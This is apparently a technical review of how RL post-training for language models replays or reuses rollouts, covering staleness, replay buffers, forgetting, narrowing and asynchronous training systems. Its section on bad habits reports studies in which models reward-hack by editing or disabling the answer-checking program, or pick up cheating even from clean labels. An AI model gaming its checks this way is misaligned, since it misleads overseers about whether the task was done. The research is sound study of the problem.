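Rescaling the rewards can change which responses Ma and colleagues' rule replays most, even though it would not change GRPO's advantages. If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, failures have almost no priority, and the learner replays mostly successes, many of them on easy problems. If the scores are 1 and −1, successes and failures of the same age have equal priority.

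### Replaying only successes

*RLEP* (2025) stores only those responses from an earlier run that a verifier has marked correct, and mixes them with fresh responses at every update of a new run. It does this for all prompts, whereas an older method it describes replaces a wrong response with a stored correct one only when the model fails. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats all the responses from a run as a record of what the model learned.

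Stored successes can help on problems from which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. If a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, each response has an advantage of zero. Adding two stored successes to the group before computing advantages gives each success an advantage of 2 and each failure an advantage of −0.5.

Leaving out old failures may also help. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* traced collapse to updates that keep lowering the probability of low-scoring responses from an old policy. In line with this, *RL Experience Replay* reports that models learned more efficiently when the researchers reserved part of the buffer for correct responses.

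A designer can get a similar effect by changing how much each response counts instead of changing the buffer. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's advantage as its reward minus an adjustable baseline $V$. With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0.5 gives successes and failures equal weight. Lowering it to 0.1 gives advantages of 0.9 and −0.1, so a success counts nine times as much as a failure. According to *RL Experience Replay*, this method was more stable than GRPO when the learner reused responses heavily.

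A buffer that keeps only successful responses tends to fill with easy problems. If the model writes ten responses to each of two problems and solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the buffer gets, on average, nine responses to the first and one to the second. The verifier usually checks only the final answer, so the buffer also keeps correct answers with faulty reasoning. When the successes come from an earlier run, the new model may copy that run's style and habits along with its solutions.

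*ExGRPO* (Zhan et al., 2026) uses a more selective rule, which Yoo and colleagues describe as correctness multiplied by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what to write next. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat on-policy training by an average of 3.5 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.6 on general ones.

*RePO* (2025), which adds stored responses to the fresh ones for each prompt, reports larger gains over GRPO, of 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 4.1 for Qwen3-1.7B. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to the method's effect, because Qwen2.5-Math models can improve even with rewards that have little to do with correctness. Tian and colleagues note that RePO's extra updates lengthen training by around 15%.

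### Reusing prompts instead of responses

A system can also reuse a prompt and have the current model answer it again. This avoids staleness because the responses and their advantages are new, but it doesn't reduce the amount of generation needed for that prompt. It resembles replaying a game level more than replaying a stored transition. Ordinary training already does this whenever it goes through its prompts more than once.

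Choosing prompts well can still save computation, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) chooses problems by a priority based on the advantages in their earlier groups. As Yoo and colleagues explain, it favours problems with the most varied rewards. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the rewards are 1 and 0, the variance of the rewards is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 10% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves.

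A rule like this can concentrate training on a few problems and neglect the rest. A problem the model has always failed has no priority, so the model might never try it again, even after improving. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* includes safeguards against both neglect and over-concentration. The researchers lacked the resources to study the settings, including the learning rate, systematically. Yoo and colleagues list Prompt Replay, another 2026 method, as an example of reusing prompts. Reusing prompts aggressively can bring early gains that later disappear, with accuracy plateauing at the same level as in ordinary training.

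Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, reuse both prompts and responses. They call their method BAPO, but it has no connection to the 2025 method of that name. It fills each batch from three sources:

- New responses to prompts on which the model had mixed results.
- New responses to prompts that the model had almost always failed. The current model retries these at regular intervals, and the program keeps those on which it now does better without solving them every time.
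- Old responses from the last three steps, to fill any remaining space. The program takes these from groups with intermediate accuracy and moves towards harder problems as the model improves.

BAPO improved on GRPO by an average of 12.5% across mathematics, planning and visual reasoning. It also solved 40.7% of the problems that the original models consistently failed. That second figure compares BAPO with models before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came from replay.

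The retries are likely to give the model too many problems on which it was merely lucky. If it has a 5% chance of solving a problem and gets eight attempts, it will succeed at least once in 34% of retries, even if it has not improved. If one success is enough to pass the threshold, the problem enters the batch, and the lucky response has an advantage of 2.65. The program also limits the list of hard prompts to the size of one batch and drops the oldest first, so recent failures get more chances than older ones.

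Prompts and responses also differ in what a model can memorise from them. A model that reuses responses trains on the same wording repeatedly, as in the faulty queue that made Pan's runs collapse. When only the prompts are reused, the model writes a new response each time, but the correct answer stays the same. It could memorise a problem's answer without learning a method that works elsewhere, and a verifier that checks only the final answer would reward it. Accuracy on the reused prompts would rise either way, so researchers need to test the model on problems that were never in the pool.

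## What language models keep, lose and inherit from their rollouts

Most systems that reuse a language model's rollouts discard them after a limited number of updates. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues instead kept every response from complete training runs, in order, and tested how much of the trained model they could rebuild from this archive.

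The main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for 1,000 updates, each on a new batch of 4,096 responses (16 to each of 256 prompts). It used MaxRL, an on-policy algorithm. Like GRPO, MaxRL compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt, but it gives more weight to hard prompts.

### Why repeating the original updates fails

The researchers first repeated the original updates on the base model, using the archived responses and rewards. This would recreate the run exactly if the arithmetic were perfectly reproducible, but the copy's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose at first and then fell to almost zero by update 100. A copy made with truncated importance weights followed the original until about update 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

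Sheng and colleagues trace the instability to the baseline, the average reward that the algorithm subtracts from each response's own reward. When a model trains on its own fresh responses, the baseline has no effect on the average update. On archived responses it does. For a prompt that the original model $\pi$ solves with probability $p$, the average update moves the copy $\hat{\pi}$ uphill on

$$p\left[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\hat{\pi}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat{\pi})\right],$$

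multiplied by the prompt's weight. Here $\pi^{+}$ is the distribution of the original model's correct responses. The first term pulls the copy towards those responses. The second comes from the baseline and pushes the copy away from the model that wrote the data. While the two models are identical, the second term is at its minimum of zero and has no slope. After a small numerical error separates them, each update can widen the gap.

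Suppose the original model gives a right and a wrong response with equal probability. As the copy's probability of the right response rises from 90% to 99%, the first term increases by about 0.10 and the second by 1.10. From 99% to 99.9%, they increase by 0.01 and 1.15. The first term cannot exceed zero, but the second has no upper limit, so the updates keep lowering the probability of a wrong response that the copy has almost stopped giving. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* found that a similar effect caused collapses with stale data.

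Measurements on a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, fit this account. As its accuracy on grade-school mathematics collapsed, its KL divergence from the original grew by several orders of magnitude. Replay with the original algorithm can also work. When the researchers trained an image classifier with MaxRL and replayed its archived guesses, the copy came within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Each guess is a single choice rather than a long chain of tokens, which may have kept small differences from building up.

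### Imitating every response

The researchers then ignored the rewards and trained the copy to imitate all the archived responses, both right and wrong, with one update per batch. This lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat{\pi})$, which the baseline raises, so it corrects small differences instead of amplifying them.

A model can improve by imitating wrong answers. Imitating the first batch doesn't change the copy on average, because the base model wrote it. But the original model's first update makes its next batch slightly better, and the copy learns this change by imitating that batch. The copy doesn't need the rewards because they have already changed what the original model writes.

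The copy followed the original's learning curve closely, with an average gap over the whole run of between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. One benchmark was Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying. A separate run raised accuracy on it from 2% to 70%. Imitation also reproduced the final results of a larger Qwen model and of runs that used GRPO.

### The order of the data

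To test the effect of order, Sheng and colleagues trained three copies on the same archive, using every response once per copy. One copy received the batches in their original order, one in reverse and one in random order.

The reversed copy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70%, close to the original model's final score, in the first 100 updates. It then fell back to about 57% as the copy reached earlier batches. The shuffled copy levelled off in between. On all four benchmarks, the copy trained in the original order ended closest to the trained model, and the reversed copy ended farthest away.

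If the latest data matters most, the rest of the archive may be unnecessary. The researchers therefore returned to the base model and trained it repeatedly on only the last batch or the last few batches. The table shows the remaining gap to the fully trained model in percentage points, averaged across several settings for the number of attempts per problem.

| Model and benchmark | Before replay | Last batch | Last 50 batches | Whole archive |
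|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.7 | – | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 4.2 | 0.8 | – | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Knights and Knaves | 71.9 | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, grade-school mathematics | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

For Qwen, a thousandth of the responses was nearly enough. SmolLM2 needed about 50 batches, although each held eight times as many responses as one of Qwen's. Each batch covered 256 prompts for both models, so the smaller model may have needed a wider range of problems rather than more answers to each. In a maze task, the last batch alone was also too little, giving a success rate of 15.7%, compared with 24.7% for the last ten batches and 25.2% for the original model.

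Sheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to find better responses rather than to learn from them. The Knights and Knaves result is the best evidence, because the base model could hardly solve the puzzles. On MATH-500, imitating just 16 responses from the last batch raised accuracy to about 68%, achieving three-quarters of the full gain. Sixteen examples can't teach much mathematics, so most of that gain probably came from a general change in how the model writes its answers.

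Other models can also learn skills from an archive. One copy trained on the last batches of two specialists matched the mathematics specialist's average accuracy on six benchmarks and scored 68% on the puzzles, compared with the puzzle specialist's 70%. On two of the four benchmarks, a model with 0.6 billion parameters learned about as much from the larger model's archive as from new responses by the fully trained model.

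### Why early data did not dominate

This strong influence of the latest data looks like the opposite of the primacy bias in agents that learn games and robot control. Several differences in set-up might explain the contrast, but no experiment has separated their effects.

The most obvious difference is how often data is reused. The copies in the order test trained on each batch once, while an agent with a high replay ratio may train on its first transitions thousands of times. Each batch was discarded after its update, so old data could not dilute new data as it does in a growing buffer. The language model started from pretrained weights and took very small steps. Its targets were fixed text, so there were no value estimates that could diverge. The data already existed, so a copy that had learned badly could not make later batches worse.

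Pretraining alone is not enough to protect a model from overtraining. When Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO on one small batch 200 times, it never recovered. The type of training probably matters too, since a Qwen model trained to imitate its last batch 200 times ended up close to the original model. Unlike imitation, DPO has a term that lowers the probability of rejected responses. However, the experiments also used different models and amounts of data, and imitating a small part of the last batch for too long lowered some scores.

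The two effects can also occur together. Unlike an agent with primacy bias, the reversed copy could still learn from later data, but that data happened to be worse.

### Forgetting under on-policy and off-policy data

Training on new data can also overwrite abilities that the data doesn't exercise, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Two studies from 2025 found that models forget less when they train on their own current responses than when they imitate responses from another source.

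In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured the average loss of accuracy on others. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the changes in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Gain, fine-tuning | Loss elsewhere | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere |
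|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO differs from fine-tuning in more than its data, so the researchers changed its other parts one at a time. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's advantage estimates learned less but forgot almost as little as those trained with GRPO.

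They also varied how fresh the data was. Fine-tuning a model on correct responses it had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts, it forgot little or nothing. With 12,000 prompts and batches of 128, a pass takes about 94 updates if each prompt supplies one response, so the data doesn't have to come from the current version of the model. Fine-tuning on the rollouts from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than the run itself.

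*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether learning from wrong responses helps a language model keep its old abilities. On science questions, it compared two on-policy methods with two that used fixed data. In each pair, one method learned from both right and wrong responses, and the other learned only from right ones. Both on-policy methods kept more of the model's old abilities than the fixed-data methods did, so learning from wrong responses did not explain the difference.

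Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that on-policy training finds a solution close to the starting model. They illustrate it with a small network that is shown a handwritten digit and counts as correct if it outputs any digit of the same parity. If the image shows a 4, the network might start with probabilities of 40% for 4, 19% for 2, 1% for 0 and 40% for odd digits. The nearest correct solution drops the odd digits and keeps the rest in proportion, which gives 67% for 4 and 32% for 2. Its KL divergence from the starting network is 0.51. Training on a dataset that labels every even digit 0 also leads to perfect answers, but the divergence is 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, on-policy training converges to the nearest correct solution.

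In this small network, divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Supervised training on the nearest correct solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that divergence matters more than the algorithm. In language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, a correlation of 0.52, with clear exceptions. When they trained a small Llama model on general knowledge, it diverged less with its own initial responses than with the larger model's (39 compared with 48), but forgot more (35 points compared with 29). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of the network's internal circuits than fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more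 slowly.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the harm to tokens in the data that conflict with the model's confident predictions. Fine-tuning data contains many of these tokens, while the model's own responses contain very few. Leaving them out of training almost eliminated forgetting, even though the rest of the data was still off-policy. A good match between model and teacher may also reduce forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), responses from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model.

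Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) make the strongest challenge to the 2025 studies in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, arguing that much of the reported forgetting came from poorly chosen settings. In Chen and colleagues' worst case, where Llama lost 38.5 points, fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. In a tool-use task, similar changes lowered the score on the new task by 1 point but prevented a 9-point loss elsewhere.

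On-policy data still had some advantages. Joshi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct ones. When both methods were tuned for learning and retention together, they performed similarly on science and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates. Poor tuning may not fully explain the results in *RL's Razor*, since that study compared dozens of settings for each method. On-policy data therefore seems to make forgetting less likely, but there are other ways to avoid it.

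None of these studies tested reinforcement learning with a replay buffer, which Shenfeld and colleagues call a gap. Rollouts from earlier in the same run are probably much safer than another model's responses, because they conflict with the current model only where training has since changed its behavior. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that learn tasks one after another. After each task, the model answers old prompts again, and the buffer stores its most confident responses in place of the original reference answers.

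### How on-policy data can narrow a model

Staying close to the starting model also has a drawback. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) found that on-policy training mostly reinforces solutions that are already likely. As GRPO raised the models' average accuracy, the share of problems they solved at least once in 256 attempts fell, and after about 300 updates it was below the base model's.

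Part of the cause is a feedback loop in which training reinforces the methods the model already uses most, because those are the ones it mostly samples. A method it uses 2% of the time is missing from most groups of 16 responses, and a problem it solves only once in several hundred attempts gives it almost nothing to learn from. Old responses in a replay buffer may slow this loop.

Training a model on one problem also affects how it answers others, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Nguyen and colleagues saved correct solutions from the base model and tracked their probability during training. Updates increasingly lowered this probability, and when it fell more between checkpoints, the number of problems solved also tended to fall more. In one case, a Qwen model that could reason in code or in ordinary language gradually stopped using code. Ordinary language had been more accurate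 on the training problems, but code had been more accurate on one test set, and the model now solved fewer problems in that set.

The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Many attempts" means at least 256 per problem. The last column gives the results for SELF, the researchers' remedy.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Base model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | one | 16.9% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
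| | many | 81.8% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| AIME 2025 | one | 7.0% | 14.1% | 14.6% |
| | many | 67.6% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
| MATH-500 | one | 59.7% | 80.4% | 79.8% |
| | many | 96.0% | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Minerva | one | 11.6% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| | many | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |

Across three models and four benchmarks, GRPO lowered the score with many attempts per problem in 10 of 12 cases. Some of the changes are small, and each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Still, the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

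SELF trains only on problems that the model's most probable answer gets wrong, and adds a penalty that keeps the base model's own responses probable, much like replaying the oldest data in the run. Given many attempts, models trained with SELF beat the base model in 9 of 12 cases. Because SELF makes both changes at once, we can't tell from these results how much the old responses contributed. But SELF too samples from the current policy, so the results show that on-policy sampling doesn't always narrow a model.

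How much weight an algorithm gives hard problems may also matter. GRPO gives the same weight to a problem the model solves 10% of the time as to one it solves 90% of the time, while MaxRL gives the harder problem nine times as much. In Sheng and colleagues' mathematics run with MaxRL, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 65% to 69%. Because 32 attempts is far fewer than 256, some narrowing could have gone unnoticed.

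*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its theory predicts that reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy, while fine-tuning keeps only the demonstrated ones. But in a real run, training can reinforce a strategy only if it appears in the samples, and rare strategies often don't.

Narrowing is compatible with the findings on forgetting because the forgetting studies mostly recorded average accuracy on other tasks, which hardly changes if a model loses a solution it found once in 200 attempts. Replaying older rollouts could help preserve such solutions and has kept outputs more varied in some experiments, but no study has tested whether it prevents the losses that Nguyen and colleagues found.

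### Whether rollouts pass on bad habits

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether replaying a run's own rollouts passes on unwanted habits such as reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task.

The closest evidence comes from models that imitate a different model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by editing either file to pass the check. The researchers collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed. About 1.2% of these were cheats.

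Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on the filtered solutions before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models hardly cheated at first, so a test before reinforcement learning would have missed the problem. Several began cheating within 100 updates. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

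To check that the cheats were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on 2,000 solutions each, varying only the share that were cheats. Cheating appeared later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%. The examples may also influence how a model cheats. The fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Qwen model disabled the checking program, while a smaller one that had learned on its own to cheat changed the puzzle's target number.

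A replay buffer that stores only successful responses has the same weakness as this filter, because a successful cheat passes the verifier. A model trained to imitate a whole archive would probably learn the cheats too, since it learns whatever the original model wrote. Sheng and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Removing every cheat may not be enough either. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, had a model write responses under one prompt, then trained it on those responses under another. The training data contained no cheats, but the model still became more likely to cheat. In 32% of the written reasoning, the model stated an aim of passing the tests, and in 20% it pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. A filter that checks only the final code would leave this reasoning in a replay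 buffer.

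## What the logs and reports of running systems show

The experiments on stale and replayed rollouts mostly used models with fewer than ten billion parameters and fairly short runs. Developers work on a much larger scale. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks to train Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. Logs and reports from running systems show how much lag real workloads produce and which responses it affects.

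Logs are much less useful for measuring the harm that lag does, because nobody assigns lag at random. Hard problems tend to get long responses, and the learner makes more updates while the model writes a long response, so old responses tend to answer harder problems than fresh ones do. An experimenter can remove this link by delaying responses chosen at random, but someone who has only the logs cannot.

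### DORA's logs

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meituan, a Chinese technology company, used to train a model with about 560 billion parameters. The system runs several versions of the policy at once, and each response comes entirely from one version. It retires the oldest version only after collecting all of that version's responses, which limits the lag without discarding any responses.

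Developers accept some lag because a synchronous run, in which the learner waits for every response, leaves hardware idle. By step 100 of one such run, the longest response had 30,720 tokens and the average one had 3,536. If all the responses start together, the hardware reserved for each one is idle 88.5% of the time on average.

Hu and colleagues analysed logs of 22,820 groups of responses, each containing 16 responses to one problem. The logs appear to come from tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, not from the production system. Each step in these runs contains 16 updates, so a response one step old is 16 to 31 updates old when the learner uses it. The table compares fresh and one-step-old responses from DORA, with the groups sorted by how many of their responses were correct.

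| Correct responses in the group | Pass rate, fresh | Pass rate, one step old | Share of fresh groups | Share of old groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 10.93% | 11.27% | 20% | 21% |
| 25–50% | 34.42% | 34.39% | 15% | 19% |
| 50–75% | 60.67% | 60.05% | 19% | 20% |
| Over 75% | 86.55% | 86.55% | 46% | 40% |
| All groups | 58.9% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |

Fresh responses passed 3.3 percentage points more often overall, but the gap within each row is at most 0.62 points. Fewer of the old responses were to easy problems, so even if they had passed as often as the fresh ones in every row, their overall pass rate would have been only 55.7%. The old responses were also longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens compared with 1,015, as expected if harder problems need longer answers.

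This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the groups seem to be sorted into rows by the same pass rates that the table compares. Suppose lag lowered a group's pass rate on a problem from 60% to 40%. The group would move from the third row to the second, alongside fresh groups that also score about 40%, and the table would not show the harm. In a finer breakdown of a different system's logs, the hardest row covers pass rates below 12.5%, and its average is exactly 6.25% for both fresh and old responses. A group of 16 in that row can have at most one correct response, so the two averages could hardly differ. Measuring each problem's difficulty beforehand with a fixed model would avoid this.

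The model's slow improvement is a better reason to think the old responses were about as good. Its pass rate rose by only 0.113 points per step, so a version three steps behind should score about 0.34 points lower.

Even so, training on good responses can harm a model. The pass rate measures the version of the model that wrote the response, but in the experiments on stale data, the updates caused the damage. A log of pass rates would not show that damage until the sampler received the damaged weights.

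Hu and colleagues' reward curves are more relevant. Over 100 steps, DORA with a lag of up to three steps closely followed the synchronous run. A system with a lag of only one step ended with lower reward, as did one that allowed three steps but switched versions mid-response. Lag alone can't explain these results, since the one-step system should then have done better than DORA. Other differences between the systems, or chance, must also matter. The curves also track only reward on the training problems, so they don't measure accuracy on new ones.

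In production, on 4,096 accelerators, DORA generated responses up to 6.2 times as fast as Meituan's synchronous system. Training with DORA raised the large model's score on a test of telecoms customer service from 47.6 to 99.3, so a model can learn a great deal from slightly old data at this scale. But Hu and colleagues compare the trained model only with its starting point and with other companies' models, which doesn't show whether it would have done better with fresh data.

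### Lag from writing and lag from waiting

Generation staleness and waiting staleness, which Li and colleagues distinguish, have different causes. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derived a formula for the average of each. When the learner is faster than the samplers, the average lag is about

$$\frac{C M}{B} + \rho.$$

Here $C$ is the number of responses in progress, $B$ is the number in a training batch, $M$ is how many times longer the slowest response in a group is than the average response, and $\rho$ is the speed of generation divided by the speed of training. The first term is the lag that builds up before the group is complete, and the second is the lag that builds up while the group waits for the learner. In one run with 120 responses in progress, batches of 240, $M = 1.42$ and $\rho = 0.63$, the formula predicts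 a lag of 0.71 + 0.63 = 1.34 policy versions, and the measured lag was 1.26. Across six runs with Qwen3-8B, the predictions were off by at most 0.27.

Average response length does not appear in the formula because longer responses slow generation and training batches by the same factor. Uneven lengths do raise the lag. Dong and colleagues found an average lag of 1.85 on prompts with long but fairly even responses (11,290 tokens on average) and 2.37 on prompts with shorter but less even ones (6,740 tokens). Long responses therefore don't necessarily make a workload stale, although the longest responses within any workload tend to be the stalest.

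GRPO adds to the lag because it needs every response in a group before it can train on any of them. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that lag fell sharply when training switched from eight responses per prompt to one.

If the samplers are faster than the learner, finished responses pile up, and every update makes the whole pile one version older. Li and colleagues saw waiting staleness grow with this backlog while generation staleness stayed fairly stable. Since the learner is already fully busy, a system can discard some of the backlog without slowing down. Which responses it discards affects what the model is trained on.

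### What a staleness filter removes

The obvious rule, discarding any response whose lag exceeds a limit, shifts the training data toward shorter responses. Dong and colleagues tested it, apparently in their simulator, on a workload with very uneven response lengths. With a limit of one version, the responses averaged 1,354 tokens, but those that reached the learner averaged 897. The longest response had 12,080 tokens, and the longest that reached the learner had 5,430. Even with a limit of four versions, the average fell from 1,351 to 1,077.

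Dropping the oldest group whenever the queue overflowed left the average response length almost unchanged (1,349 before and 1,344 after). The time a finished response spends waiting has little to do with its length, so a filter based on waiting time is roughly neutral. Total lag also includes the time the model spent writing the response, so filtering on it favours short responses.

Favouring short responses also favours easy problems, which can make training look better than it is. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and gets equal numbers of each, so its average success rate is 50%. If a filter removes a tenth of the easy responses and half of the hard ones, the success rate among the rest is 59%, although the model has learned nothing.

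When Li and colleagues filtered training data by total lag, reward late in training was higher than in a synchronous run, but accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was lower. The filter may have removed a disproportionate share of hard problems, since in a separate test with a model that did not change, problems with lower accuracy tended to have greater lag. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not directly report the difficulty of the discarded problems.

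Their own method, PACE, discards more when the backlog is larger and counts the two kinds of lag differently. When the sampler receives new weights in the middle of a response, the program checks how much they change the probabilities of the tokens already written. It then ranks responses by

$$\text{waiting staleness} + F \times \text{generation staleness},$$

where $F$ is near 0 if the probabilities changed little compared with recent responses, and near 1 if they changed a lot. Suppose response A has a generation staleness of 4 and a waiting staleness of 1, while response B has 0 and 3. By total lag, A is staler (5 compared with 3). If the change in A's probabilities ranks at the 30th percentile, $F$ is about 0.03 and A's score is only 1.1, so PACE would discard B first.

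The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks. The second column is for a model that could run code while solving problems.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B with code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Filter by total lag | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Filter by adjusted generation staleness only | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

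Filtering by total lag beat no filter in both cases, so its bias towards easy problems did less harm than a large backlog. PACE did better still and kept most of the speed of asynchronous training. In one comparison, it took 28 seconds per step, while training without a filter took 26 and synchronous training took 97. Discarding responses at random would also have shrunk the backlog, but none of the filters did this, so it is unclear how much the choice of which responses to discard contributed. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks.

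DORA's logs suggest that filtering out stale data could disproportionately remove useful data. Groups with 8 to 11 correct responses out of 16, from which GRPO learns most, had four times the reward variance of groups with 15 or 16 correct. They were also slightly staler, with an average lag of 0.96 steps compared with 0.87. Because this difference is small, a mild filter might remove few of the more useful groups.

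### What developers report about their settings

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model with 106 billion parameters. The samplers switch to new weights in the middle of a response, and the system discards any response generated by more than eight versions of the policy. Steps took about 25 minutes, so a response would need roughly three hours to exceed this limit. The rule probably removes few responses except those from very long agent tasks.

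*GLM-5* (2026) describes a stricter limit, which counts versions from the oldest one that generated any part of a response to the one that trains on it. Suppose version 10 starts a response, version 14 finishes it, and the learner trains on it at version 19. INTELLECT-3's rule would keep the response because only five versions generated it, but GLM-5's rule with a threshold of eight would remove it because version 10 is nine versions behind version 19. *GLM-5* does not state the threshold where it explains the rule.

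A second rule in INTELLECT-3 may also favour short responses. The system excludes a whole response if any token's importance weight falls below 0.00001. If this happened to one token in 100,000, independently of the others, the rule would exclude 1% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 39% of those with 50,000.

Interruptions can have the same effect even without a filter. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) warns against restarting interrupted responses from scratch, because short ones are more likely to finish before an interruption. With a 1% chance of interruption per 1,000 tokens, 99% of 1,000-token responses would finish on the first attempt, but only 61% of 50,000-token ones. DeepSeek's system therefore saves every token as the model writes it and resumes from the last saved token.

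These selection effects also limit what theory can guarantee. The convergence analysis in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* assumes that delay makes responses older but does not change which ones reach the learner. It explicitly excludes systems with time limits or a maximum lag, so it does not cover the rules in INTELLECT-3 and GLM-5.

Developers say less about deliberate reuse. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), on models for operations research, compares making one update per batch of 256 responses with making up to four. The version with more updates also recalculates its baselines and skips groups that have become too stale, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reuse. GLM-5 repeats some responses to replace those lost when a coding environment crashes. The system removes the affected responses and, if more than half of the group is left, fills the gaps with copies of the others. In a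 group of 16 with six crashes, six responses could count twice.

Neither Senghaas and colleagues nor GLM-5's developers report, in their descriptions of these rules, what share of responses the rules remove or how difficult the affected problems were. INTELLECT-3's benchmark scores were still rising when training ended, and Reflection saw no plateau with Beam. Lag evidently did not stop these models from improving, but without a matching run on fresh data, we can't tell from their scores whether lag made them worse at long, hard problems or narrowed the range of solutions they find.

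Later training stages make any such effect harder to trace. DeepSeek combined more than ten specialist models into one by training that model on its own responses, with the specialists as teachers. GLM-5's developers used a similar final stage to recover skills that earlier stages had weakened. Some of the missing evidence may already exist, since GLM-5's system records which model versions generated each response. Publishing the lengths of the discarded responses, along with the original model's pass rate on the same problems, would show whether the filter had made training easier.
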